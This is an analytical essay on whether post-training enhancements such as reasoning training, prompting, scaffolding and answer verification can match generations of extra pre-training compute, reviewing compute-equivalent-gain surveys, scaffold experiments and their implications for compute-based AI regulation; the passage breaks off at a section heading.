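# Can post-training enhancements substitute for generations of pre-training compute?

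## The claim and what would count as leapfrogging

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first is pre-training, in which they train a neural network on a vast body of text and code to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is called the base model. A post-training enhancement is anything that later improves the base model's performance, such as further training on chosen examples, reinforcement learning, a better prompt, a web browser, or software that lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer. Pre-training has historically taken nearly all the computing power, so it matters to anyone who pays for AI or tries to regulate it how much pre-training these enhancements can replace.

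Heim and Koessler (2024) addressed this question in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while discussing whether laws should single out models by how much computation went into training them. They agreed that enhancements can make a model much better, but expected a limit to this for the foreseeable future. They thought enhancements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" or "skip multiple generations" of compute scaling, so that it performed like a model with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On this view, enhancements may make a model more capable without much changing how it compares with far larger models. Heim and Koessler hedged all of these claims, and suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about an order of magnitude in case enhancements improved.

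They had two reasons. First, the gains known at the time were well short of several generations. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed these gains and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute and some more than a twentyfold increase, which would still save a lot of money. Second, some enhancements work better on larger models, and these would widen the gap between small and large models.

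Heim and Koessler's paper is dated 6 August 2024, five weeks before OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). o1 was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training pushes it towards the attempts that score well, to make it work through a long chain of thought before answering. The claim therefore predates the kind of enhancement that has since mattered most. Heim and Koessler did allow that pre-training might become less crucial, but they expected any such shift to be gradual.

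### From compute to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is usually approximated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a little over 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Scaling laws describe a pattern researchers have found in which a model's average error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as training compute grows, so long as developers split the compute sensibly between a larger network and more text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining avoidable error, which makes progress expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ about $70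 million, at 2024 rental prices. Lower prediction error usually brings better performance on tasks people care about, though not evenly. Some abilities seem to arrive in jumps, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse before doing better. The laws also summarise past experiments and are not guaranteed to hold at sizes nobody has tried.

Enhancements work on the model that pre-training leaves behind. Davidson and colleagues sort them into five families:

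- Tools: OpenAI taught GPT-3 to look things up in a web browser by training it on demonstrations from people who did the same (WebGPT).
- Prompting: the user asks the model to think step by step, or shows it a few solved examples first.
- Scaffolding: a program such as AutoGPT has GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, store it, and carry the tasks out one after another.
- Choosing among solutions: the model attempts a maths problem 100 times, and a second model, trained to spot correct answers, picks which attempt to submit.
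- Data: developers train a small model on detailed explanations that a larger one wrote, a method known as distillation.

The survey came out before reasoning models, and none of its families covers the large-scale reinforcement learning behind them. Its finding that the extra training typically took less than 1% of pre-training compute has also dated quickly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, but that the compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Reinforcement learning on that scale is still a post-training enhancement under the definition, but it no longer clearly takes much less compute than the pre-training it would replace.

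### The compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a trivia test. Davidson and colleagues make such gains comparable by converting them into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* without an enhancement and *p\** with it, then *C′* is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p\**. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is *C′/C*. For example, if the enhanced model does as well as an unenhanced one with five times the training compute, the CEG is 5.

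For example, researchers made Toolformer, one of the systems in the survey, by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Pre-training GPT-J took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning added roughly 10¹⁹, about a thousandth as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3, whose pre-training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. A model without these tools would need more pre-training compute than GPT-3 to do as well, so the gain is at least 3.1 × 10²³ divided by 1.5 × 10²², or a little over 20.

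A CEG applies to a particular task, whereas more pre-training tends to improve most tasks at once. On another set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model with only seven times its compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had access to a translator, so its gain there was 1. The definition also assumes that developers used their compute as effectively as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below what later scaling laws recommend. A better-balanced model would have matched it with less compute, so the true gain could be somewhat under 20. The CEG also leaves out the added cost of each use, which Davidson and colleagues track separately. A chain of thought, for example, can make an answer about ten times as expensive to produce.

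### How many generations a gain is worth

OpenAI's whole-number GPT releases are the usual yardstick for a generation. Each took about 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. Because product names no longer indicate compute, it is safer to define a generation as a 100-fold increase in compute.

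Since scaling works by ratios, the conversion from gains to generations is logarithmic:

number of generations = log(CEG) / log(size of one generation)

A tenfold gain is half a generation, because two tenfold gains multiply to 100. Two generations need a gain of 100 × 100, or 10,000. At constant prices, a developer would have to spend $70 billion to get the same improvement by scaling up a $7 million run.

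| Compute-equivalent gain | Generations, if one is 100 times | Generations, if one is 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 |

The right-hand column is there because Heim and Koessler don't put a number on "generation" where they make the claim. In the same part of the paper, they sort models into tiers a factor of ten apart: below the frontier (10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP at the time), at the frontier, and above it. If a tier is a generation, skipping two takes a 100-fold gain. Their other phrase, "orders of magnitude more compute", also means at least 100-fold if the plural is taken literally. The gain needed to refute the claim is therefore somewhere between 100-fold and 10,000-fold, and a 300-fold gain would refute it under one definition but not the other.

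This affects how convincing their first reason is. If a generation is a 100-fold increase in compute, the typical gains in the survey are each worth between a third and two thirds of a generation, which leaves a wide margin for the claim. If a generation is a 10-fold increase, a single 20-fold gain already skips one, and two of them would skip more than two and a half if they multiplied in full. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have combined enhancements to good effect, but leave open whether the gains multiply in full and how large the combined gain can be.

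Gains may also accumulate over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats enhancements as a multiplier separate from growth in training compute. It uses Anthropic's informal estimate, given without reasoning, that they add a further threefold improvement in efficiency each year. At that pace, a model whose pre-training stayed fixed would gain a factor of 100 in a little over four years. But training compute at the frontier has been growing about 4.5 times a year, which would be more than 500-fold over the same period. The old model would overtake what used to be the next generation but fall further behind the current one, which would also have the new enhancements.

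### Three comparisons

People who say that a small model has "caught up" may have any of three comparisons in mind. An experiment by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, happens to contain all of them. They took base models of five sizes from one family, Qwen2.5, and trained two versions of each on the outputs of a much larger teacher. The plain version learned from the teacher's short answers. The reasoning version learned from answers to the same prompts with the teacher's reasoning mode switched on, so that only the presence of the reasoning differed. These are the average scores on open-ended maths problems for the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters:

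| Comparison | Enhanced smaller model | What it is up against |
|---|---|---|
| Own-base | 3B with reasoning training: 55.4 | 3B without it: 39.9 |
| One-sided | 3B with reasoning training: 55.4 | 14B without it: 53.6 |
| Like-for-like | 3B with reasoning training: 55.4 | 14B with it: 74.7 |

The own-base comparison sets an enhanced model against itself without the enhancement. In this experiment the plain version had some ordinary fine-tuning, so it is not a bare base model. This comparison shows that the enhancement works but nothing about leapfrogging. In the one-sided comparison, only the smaller model has the enhancement, and here the 3B model narrowly wins. When both models have the enhancement, it loses by 19 points. It trailed by about 14 before the reasoning training, so the gap on these problems grew. The gap also grew on both kinds of multiple-choice test and shrank only on general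 open-ended questions, from about 14 points to 9.5. Assuming that both sizes were trained on the same amount of text, the larger model had nearly five times the pre-training compute, so the one-sided win spanned only about a third of a generation.

An enhancement can lift a small model past a plain large one by any margin and still leave it just as far behind a large model with the same enhancement. Suppose the small model has compute *C*, the large one has 100*C*, and the gain from the enhancement is *g*. The enhanced small model performs like a plain model with compute *g* × *C*, a product that an essay on software progress from Epoch AI calls effective compute. If *g* is above 100, it beats the plain large model. But the enhanced large model performs like a plain model with compute *g* × 100*C*, so the small one is still exactly one generation behind, whether *g* is 10 or 10 million. To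 match the large model when both are enhanced, the small model would have to gain 100 times as much from the enhancement as the large one does.

That could happen on some tasks. A search engine should help most where a model has memorised least. A calculator may bring models of every size to full marks on an arithmetic test, though equal scores on an easy test are weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Gains can also grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the CEG as a function of compute, so any single multiplier holds only at a stated scale. In an example Epoch AI's essay takes from the paper, replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer design behind current language models gave a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This was an improvement to pre-training, measured at tiny scales,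 but a post-training enhancement that behaved the same way would push the large model further ahead.

Heim and Koessler's second reason depends on this pattern, but the evidence they cite for it is weaker than it looks. They cite Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), who write in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* that step-by-step prompting seems to help only models with more than about 50 billion parameters. But that limit is the paper's starting point, and its main result is a way around it. Li, Hessel and colleagues sampled 30 worked explanations per question from GPT-3 and trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters to imitate them. Before this training, the largest of these models scored 17.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when prompted to reason, which is worse than guessing. Afterwards it scored 67.0%, compared with 63.0% for the same model trained only on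 the answers. On QuaRel, a test about everyday physical relationships, it scored 83.8% after training on the explanations and 59.0% after training only on the answers, while GPT-3 scored 86.9%.

So a small model may gain nothing from an enhancement in one form and a good deal from it in another. However, the result depends on a teacher more than 100 times larger, and the student's compute figure excludes the teacher's pre-training. This kind of distillation lets a model reach an existing level of ability with less compute, which is different from reaching a level that no large model has yet attained. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) later provided better support for the second reason, reporting that reinforcement learning improves scores faster in models that saw more pre-training data and, to a lesser extent, in larger models.

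Heim and Koessler's remark about relative capabilities makes most sense as a like-for-like claim, comparing enhanced models with larger enhanced models. They advise regulators to judge models as enhanced systems (ChatGPT rather than the bare GPT-4), and the larger models will be enhanced too. Yet the figures behind their first reason are compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), which make a one-sided comparison between an enhanced model and larger plain ones. The mismatch doesn't matter when the gains are small, because an enhanced model that cannot beat a plain one a generation up will not beat the enhanced version either, unless the enhancement makes the larger model worse. A CEG of 10,000, however, would refute the one-sided version of the claim but not the like-for-like version.

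Comparing a small model with a larger one can also mislead when the larger one is older. gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, with the same training compute. Enhancements account for part of that, but so do five years of improvements in training data and pre-training methods, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

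Comparisons that enhance only the smaller model can still reflect real conditions, because the larger model does not always get the enhancement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's post-training methods were good enough for GPT-5 to beat GPT-4.5 with less total training compute, but applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI could spare. Customers in 2025 therefore could not choose a model of that size with the same enhancements.

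## Surveys that convert benchmark gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first attempt to measure post-training enhancements in terms of training compute in December 2023, nine months before o1. They reviewed fourteen examples from the research literature, using one paper for each, and ran no experiments of their own. Where the data allowed, they calculated compute-equivalent gains from the published scores.

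Their usual method, also used for the Toolformer figure, is to find a smaller enhanced model that outscores a larger plain one, from the same family if possible, and take the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound. This bound is limited by the range of model sizes that were trained. Where a paper tested the plain model at three or more sizes, they could instead fit a straight line of score against the logarithm of training compute and estimate how much compute the plain model would need to reach the enhanced score. These estimates can go beyond the range of trained sizes, and the largest numbers in the survey come from extending a line far past the biggest model used to fit it.

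When several pairs of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest ratio. This makes sense if the ratios are lower bounds, because the highest lower bound is the most informative. But if an enhancement helps some sizes of model more than others, keeping the highest ratio also selects the size at which the enhancement appears most effective.

### Verification, chain of thought and Minerva

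Answer verification is one of the better-supported cases. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems and had them answer each test problem once. To build a verifier, they had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict those labels. For each test problem, the verifier then picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct out of 100. With the full training set, a 6B model with verification beat a fine-tuned 175B model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so verification improved performance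 by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would.

This comparison is fairer than most because both models come from one family, and the baseline was trained on the same problems and already wrote out its working. (A 6B model that Cobbe and colleagues trained to give only the final answer scored 5.2%, against 20.6% with the steps.) Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the pre-training compute. Answering questions takes much more, because writing and rating 100 solutions uses about 200 times as much compute as writing one. A single answer from the 175B model uses only about 26 times as much as one from the 6B model, so the small model needed seven or eight times as much compute per question as the large model it beat. Verification also helped the 175B model, and needed fewer training problems to do so.

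Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting using results from PaLM, a family of Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K and another set of maths problems, asking the 62B model to reason step by step raised its score by more than moving to the 540B model did, which implies a gain of about 9. The gain was more than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle and less than 9 on most other tests.

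Using PaLM inflates the gain, though. Google trained all three sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, which is about 90 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than one and a half for the largest. The 540B model, like GPT-3, had therefore seen too little text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. That is at most 0.15 of a generation, compared with half a generation for the same prompting technique on PaLM. The newer tests were also less mathematical, so the change of models may not explain the whole drop.

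The survey's most extreme numbers come from Minerva. To build it, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022) trained the PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages, cleaned with the formulas kept intact. They also tried majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of school mathematics.

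| Model size | MATH: plain PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva with voting | GSM8K: plain PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva | GSM8K: Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| 62B | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| 540B | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 |

On MATH, Minerva 8B beats plain PaLM 540B by 14.1 to 8.8. The larger model took about 67 times the compute, so the gain from fine-tuning is above 67. The fitted line gives 1,700, and 1,200,000 once voting is added. The arithmetic behind such figures is simple:

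gain ≈ 10^(points gained / points that a tenfold increase in compute brings the plain model)

Across the three plain PaLM models, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 4 points on MATH. Minerva 8B gained 12.6 points, equivalent to a little over three tenfold increases in compute. With voting, it gained 23.9 points, equivalent to about six tenfold increases.

Taken literally, the last figure means that plain PaLM would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 2,400 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, to solve a quarter of a set of school maths problems. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line fit. Scores often rise slowly while a model can solve almost nothing and much faster later, so a line through 1.5, 4.4 and 8.8% is probably a poor guide to the compute needed to reach 25%. On GSM8K, where plain PaLM's scores had already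 risen from near zero, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 29 points. Minerva 62B gained 19 points there, more than the 8B model gained on MATH, but the same method equates its fine-tuning to only about a fivefold increase in training compute.

Cobbe and colleagues had already used a similar line to estimate, naively by their own account, that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that training on a large set of similar problems, which GPT-3.5 wrote with solutions in code, raised a model of only 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier then brought the score above 80%. By the earlier estimate, reaching that score with such a small model would be equivalent to making it millions of times larger.

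Even the lower bound of 67 needs care. None of the papers and mathematical web pages had been in PaLM's original training data, so the comparison sets a small model that has studied maths against a large one that mostly has not. A developer who wanted better maths from pre-training would put such texts into pre-training. And once the large model gets the same material it is far ahead again: Minerva 540B beats Minerva 8B by 19.5 points on MATH, whereas the plain models were 7.3 apart. (On GSM8K the gap shrank, from 52.4 points to 42.6.)

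### The range of gains and their costs

A summary that Davidson and colleagues published with Epoch AI puts the survey's typical gain at 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks", and the qualification matters, because most enhancements have benchmarks on which they do little. Here are some of the survey's other figures beside the cases above:

| Enhancement | Highest gain | Lower gain on other tests | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
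|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model solved examples | above 26 | about 2 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 67 | 1.2 to 2 | none | 10 |
| Retrieving similar text (RETRO) | 43 | almost none | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Answer verification | above 26 | one test only | 0.05% | 200 |
| Tree search by an agent (LATS) | about 400, from two data points | above 10 | none | 80 |
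| Maths fine-tuning (Minerva) | above 67 | about 5 | 10% | 1 |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 | none | 0.3% | 1 |

Most enhancements need a one-time addition of less than 1% of pre-training compute. Minerva is the main exception. Its 8B version, which supplies the bound of 67, was trained on 164 billion tokens on top of the original 780 billion. By token count, that is about a fifth of pre-training compute, more than the 10% in the table. The compute needed per answer ranges from no increase to 200 times as much. Enhancements with higher gains tend to need more compute, either up front or per answer. The compute figures also leave out labour. One refinement of verification, which trains the verifier on human judgements of each step, used about 0.001% of pre-training compute but needed 800,000 labels, which means thousands of hours of work.

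Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* suggests that a tenfold increase in compute moves a model up by a bit more than one standard deviation among human professionals, with huge error bars. The estimate rests partly on GPT-4 scoring about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take. By that measure, a typical enhancement improves a model by roughly one standard deviation on the tasks the enhancement suits.

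The estimated gain can depend heavily on the test, as it does for InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that human raters would prefer. When raters compared the models' answers, the fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and the reinforcement learning added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures to get 3,900. The largest GPT-3 model in the comparison is only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so comparing them could not have directly shown a gain that large.

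Rater preference was also the training's target, and Davidson and colleagues call the resulting measure overly optimistic. The 1.3B InstructGPT still beat plain 175B GPT-3 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarisation, a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 130. The same training is therefore worth about 1.8 generations by rater preference, one generation on the truthfulness and summarisation tests, and nothing on many other language benchmarks, where it showed no gain.

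### Weaknesses of the measure

A high CEG can mean that the enhancement is strong or that extra pre-training does little for the task, and readers cannot tell which from the CEG alone. The measure also fails when larger models score worse than smaller ones. In the second estimate for chain of thought, the plain 175B model scored below the plain 52B model on a set of algebra questions called Aqua. The formula then gave a "gain" of 0.05, which implies that the prompting did harm, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. If the plain model's scores had stayed flat as it grew, the gain would have been infinite.

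Selection also pushes the figures up. People who invent an enhancement choose the benchmarks, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model if their method performs better. RETRO's gain of 43 comes from a dataset of Wikipedia text, and RETRO made almost no difference on two of the other three datasets. Many gains are also narrow. For example, a verifier trained on maths problems improves only maths, though developers can often build a similar enhancement for another field.

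Weak baselines remain a problem in newer work. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter meant to make a common form of reinforcement learning more efficient. Where the filter helped, training reached the baseline's final accuracy with 22 to 23% fewer generated tokens. But on one model, letting the baseline's learning rate decay brought it within half a point of the filter, and when both used that schedule, the filter added nothing at the end of training. Much of a reported gain can therefore disappear when the baseline is set up more carefully. The survey's PaLM figures have the same weakness on a larger scale.

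Because a CEG can change with scale, Davidson and colleagues avoided extrapolating to larger models. They also note that the CEG could equally well be defined as how much less compute a developer could use while keeping performance the same. The two definitions agree only if the gain is constant across model sizes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also uses the CEG, and tests whether it changes with scale by comparing each new method with its predecessor at both a baseline and a higher level of compute.

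Scaffolding poses a different problem because it often lets a model attempt tasks that a bare model cannot. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory equipment so that it could plan and run chemical syntheses. No amount of pre-training would let a model operate the equipment without that connection. For such tasks, Davidson and colleagues decline to convert the improvement into training compute and suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead.

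### Whether gains multiply

A typical enhancement is equivalent to less than one generation of pre-training, or a 100-fold increase in training compute, but developers can use many at once. Five enhancements, each equivalent to a 10-fold increase, would together equal a 100,000-fold increase if their gains multiplied in full, which is two and a half generations. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would be much lower than the product of the individual gains, but they lacked the data to test this because few papers report gains from enhancements both separately and together.

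On the fitted line for MATH, adding majority voting to Minerva's fine-tuning raises the estimated compute gain from 1,700 to 1,200,000, which implies that voting is worth a factor of about 700. A rough check against published results for the fine-tuned models does not show a factor that large. Minerva 8B with voting scores 25.4, below the 27.6 that Minerva 62B scores with a single answer, so here voting is worth less than a sevenfold increase in compute. Voting did better at the next size up, where Minerva 62B with voting beat Minerva 540B with a single answer, though the 540B model had trained on only 26 billion fine-tuning tokens, compared with 109 billion for the 62B model.

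AlphaCode is a system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with 1 billion parameters and raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the additions lowered the score slightly. With all six, a model with 300 million parameters solved 7.5%, slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter model solved without them. This suggests that the combined gain was equivalent to using about 6 times as much training compute.

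Pre-training researchers have since run the kind of controlled test that the survey lacked. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several changes to network design and training, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined changes produced a 7.9-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the predicted gain. These changes were not post-training enhancements, so the exact fraction may not apply to those.

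Post-training can also reduce the gain from another enhancement. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that as they fine-tuned a model for longer, its single answers kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was right began to fall after the first few passes through the data. The model had become overconfident and kept making similar attempts. They stopped after two passes so that the verifier would have a variety of solutions to choose from.

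*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) found the same tension in multi-step tool-use tasks. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, allowing up to 128 attempts per task. The post-trained models were much better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the base models solved more tasks at least once in most settings. On an online shopping test, the largest Gemma 4 base model eventually solved over 85% of tasks, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. After post-training, models either always or never solved many of the tasks they had previously solved some of the time.

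The base models needed a simple harness to do this, and it raised their average single-attempt score on one benchmark from 5.6% to 15.6%. The same harness made the post-trained models worse. So a developer who has separately measured the gains from post-training, repeated attempts and a harness on a base model cannot multiply them to get the combined gain. The comparison favours base models in one respect, because solving a task once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded.

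Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined effect of these gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, posted in March 2024 as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. They wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after someone releases or steals its weights and outsiders keep adding new enhancements. They started with the survey's gains, added some others, and reduced most of them to guess the effect on an "average task". For example, they reduced InstructGPT's gain from 3,900 to 30.

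They then assumed that each new enhancement keeps only part of its value. Solved examples in the prompt count for 26 and chain of thought for 3, but because the two overlap they raised the 3 to the power of 0.5, which gives a joint gain of 45 instead of 78. Across the five families of enhancement they sorted the totals from highest to lowest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

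By October 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplied together, these give about 860 million. The formula reduces that to about 45,000, which would still be more than two 100-fold generations. However, the result depends heavily on the constant of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. At 0.3, the lowest value they consider defensible, the result is about 1,200, or one and a half generations. At 0.8, the highest, it is over 2 million. They estimate the trend as a tenfold gain per year, with a range of 4-fold to 40-fold.

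One result did encourage them to expect that more gains would multiply when combined. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several pieces of information, a scaffold called ReAct was worth about 4 times the training compute, and another called LATS about 400 times. Together they were worth about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of the two. But these figures come from a line through the scores of only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differ by 15 points. On such a line, multiplying compute gains is equivalent to adding points. ReAct added 9 points, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. The result also comes from a single dataset, on which scaffolding works unusually well.

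Lifland and colleagues described their work as incomplete and partly guesswork, and said that the average task was ill-defined. They did not hold the computation spent on enhancements fixed, which biased the trend upwards, though they thought enhancements missing from their list might roughly cancel this out. They also gave a plausible but purely intuitive reason to doubt very large totals. They argued that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, a gap they put at a factor of about 10,000. Yet a total of 45,000 would more than close that gap on the average task. Either the total is too high or it does not apply to a model as weak as GPT-2, and in both cases it is poor evidence that enhancements had already skipped two generations.

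Lifland's later notes, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), still list the tenfold annual figure but advise taking it "very lightly". Other attempts to express progress as training compute remain just as uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That estimate also includes improvements in pre-training.

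Davidson and colleagues and Lifland and colleagues both proposed the same remedy, which is to test one family of models with different combinations of enhancements and record the scores. Such experiments are rare partly because interest in any one model fades quickly. Aaron Scher estimates that developers spend a little under a year on each base model and only a few months on each flagship version built from it. People have little reason to keep finding better ways to use an old model once a better or cheaper one is available, and the tasks they most want models to do also change every couple of years.

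## Experiments with scaffolding and extra computation at the time of use

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, ran one of the few experiments of this kind (METR, 2024). It wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after a safety evaluation if its developer kept improving it, or if someone stole it and added better tools. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still useful because it separates the gains from the developer's post-training from those that outsiders can add afterwards.

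### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR built agents, which are programs that prompt a language model for its next action (such as running a command), carry out that action and feed the result back to the model. It ran them on 195 tasks, including solving programming puzzles, repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering hard questions with a browser.

METR first tested three models in the same basic scaffold, starting with the GPT-4 base model, then the version OpenAI released in March 2023, and then the June 2023 update. It then kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions chose among the eight.

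| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training therefore produced most of the improvement. METR put what it describes as nontrivial effort into scaffolding, which added only another 8 points, and that gain could be due to chance.

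METR also put GPT-3.5 Turbo into its best scaffold. Moving from that agent to the GPT-4 one improved the score by about as much as OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4. The comparison doesn't show a smaller model catching up, even though the post-training gain sounds equivalent to a large step in pre-training. If the gap was about 26 points, the GPT-3.5 agent completed roughly 12% of the tasks. It would then have beaten the GPT-4 base model, which had no enhancements, but trailed GPT-4 with the same enhancements by 26 points. OpenAI never published GPT-3.5 Turbo's training compute, so nobody outside the company can convert the step between the models into an exact compute multiple.

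Some features of the study exaggerate the effect of post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and it chose some tasks because a GPT-4 agent could do at least a few of them. Other features understate the effect. METR tuned its scaffolds mainly on GPT-4, so a better-tuned GPT-3.5 agent might have narrowed the gap between the two models to less than the 26 points gained from post-training. METR could also fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights.

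Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A bad scaffold could hurt performance considerably, even though a sophisticated one did little better than a simple one.

### Commercial coding agents as scaffolds

Companies have put far more work into scaffolds since then. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that each company optimised for its own models. METR (2026) tested whether these agents extend a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

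METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. To test the differences, METR drew many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so there was no clear difference between the two. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done slightly worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

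Both products are designed for a user who checks in, but METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering the user more work anyway. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex might also do better, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Earlier trials with three other models had not produced major improvements.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares several harnesses on two models and supports the same conclusion about accuracy, but not about token use. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

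One exception is CORE-Bench, in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high there in Claude Code as in the benchmark's usual scaffold. Switching scaffolds can therefore still matter a lot when the first one suits the model or the task badly. One plausible reason it usually matters less is that developers now train models to plan, use tools and check their own work, which leaves less for the scaffold to add. None of these newer tests includes a larger model for comparison, so they don't yield a compute-equivalent gain.

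### Exchange rates between training and inference compute

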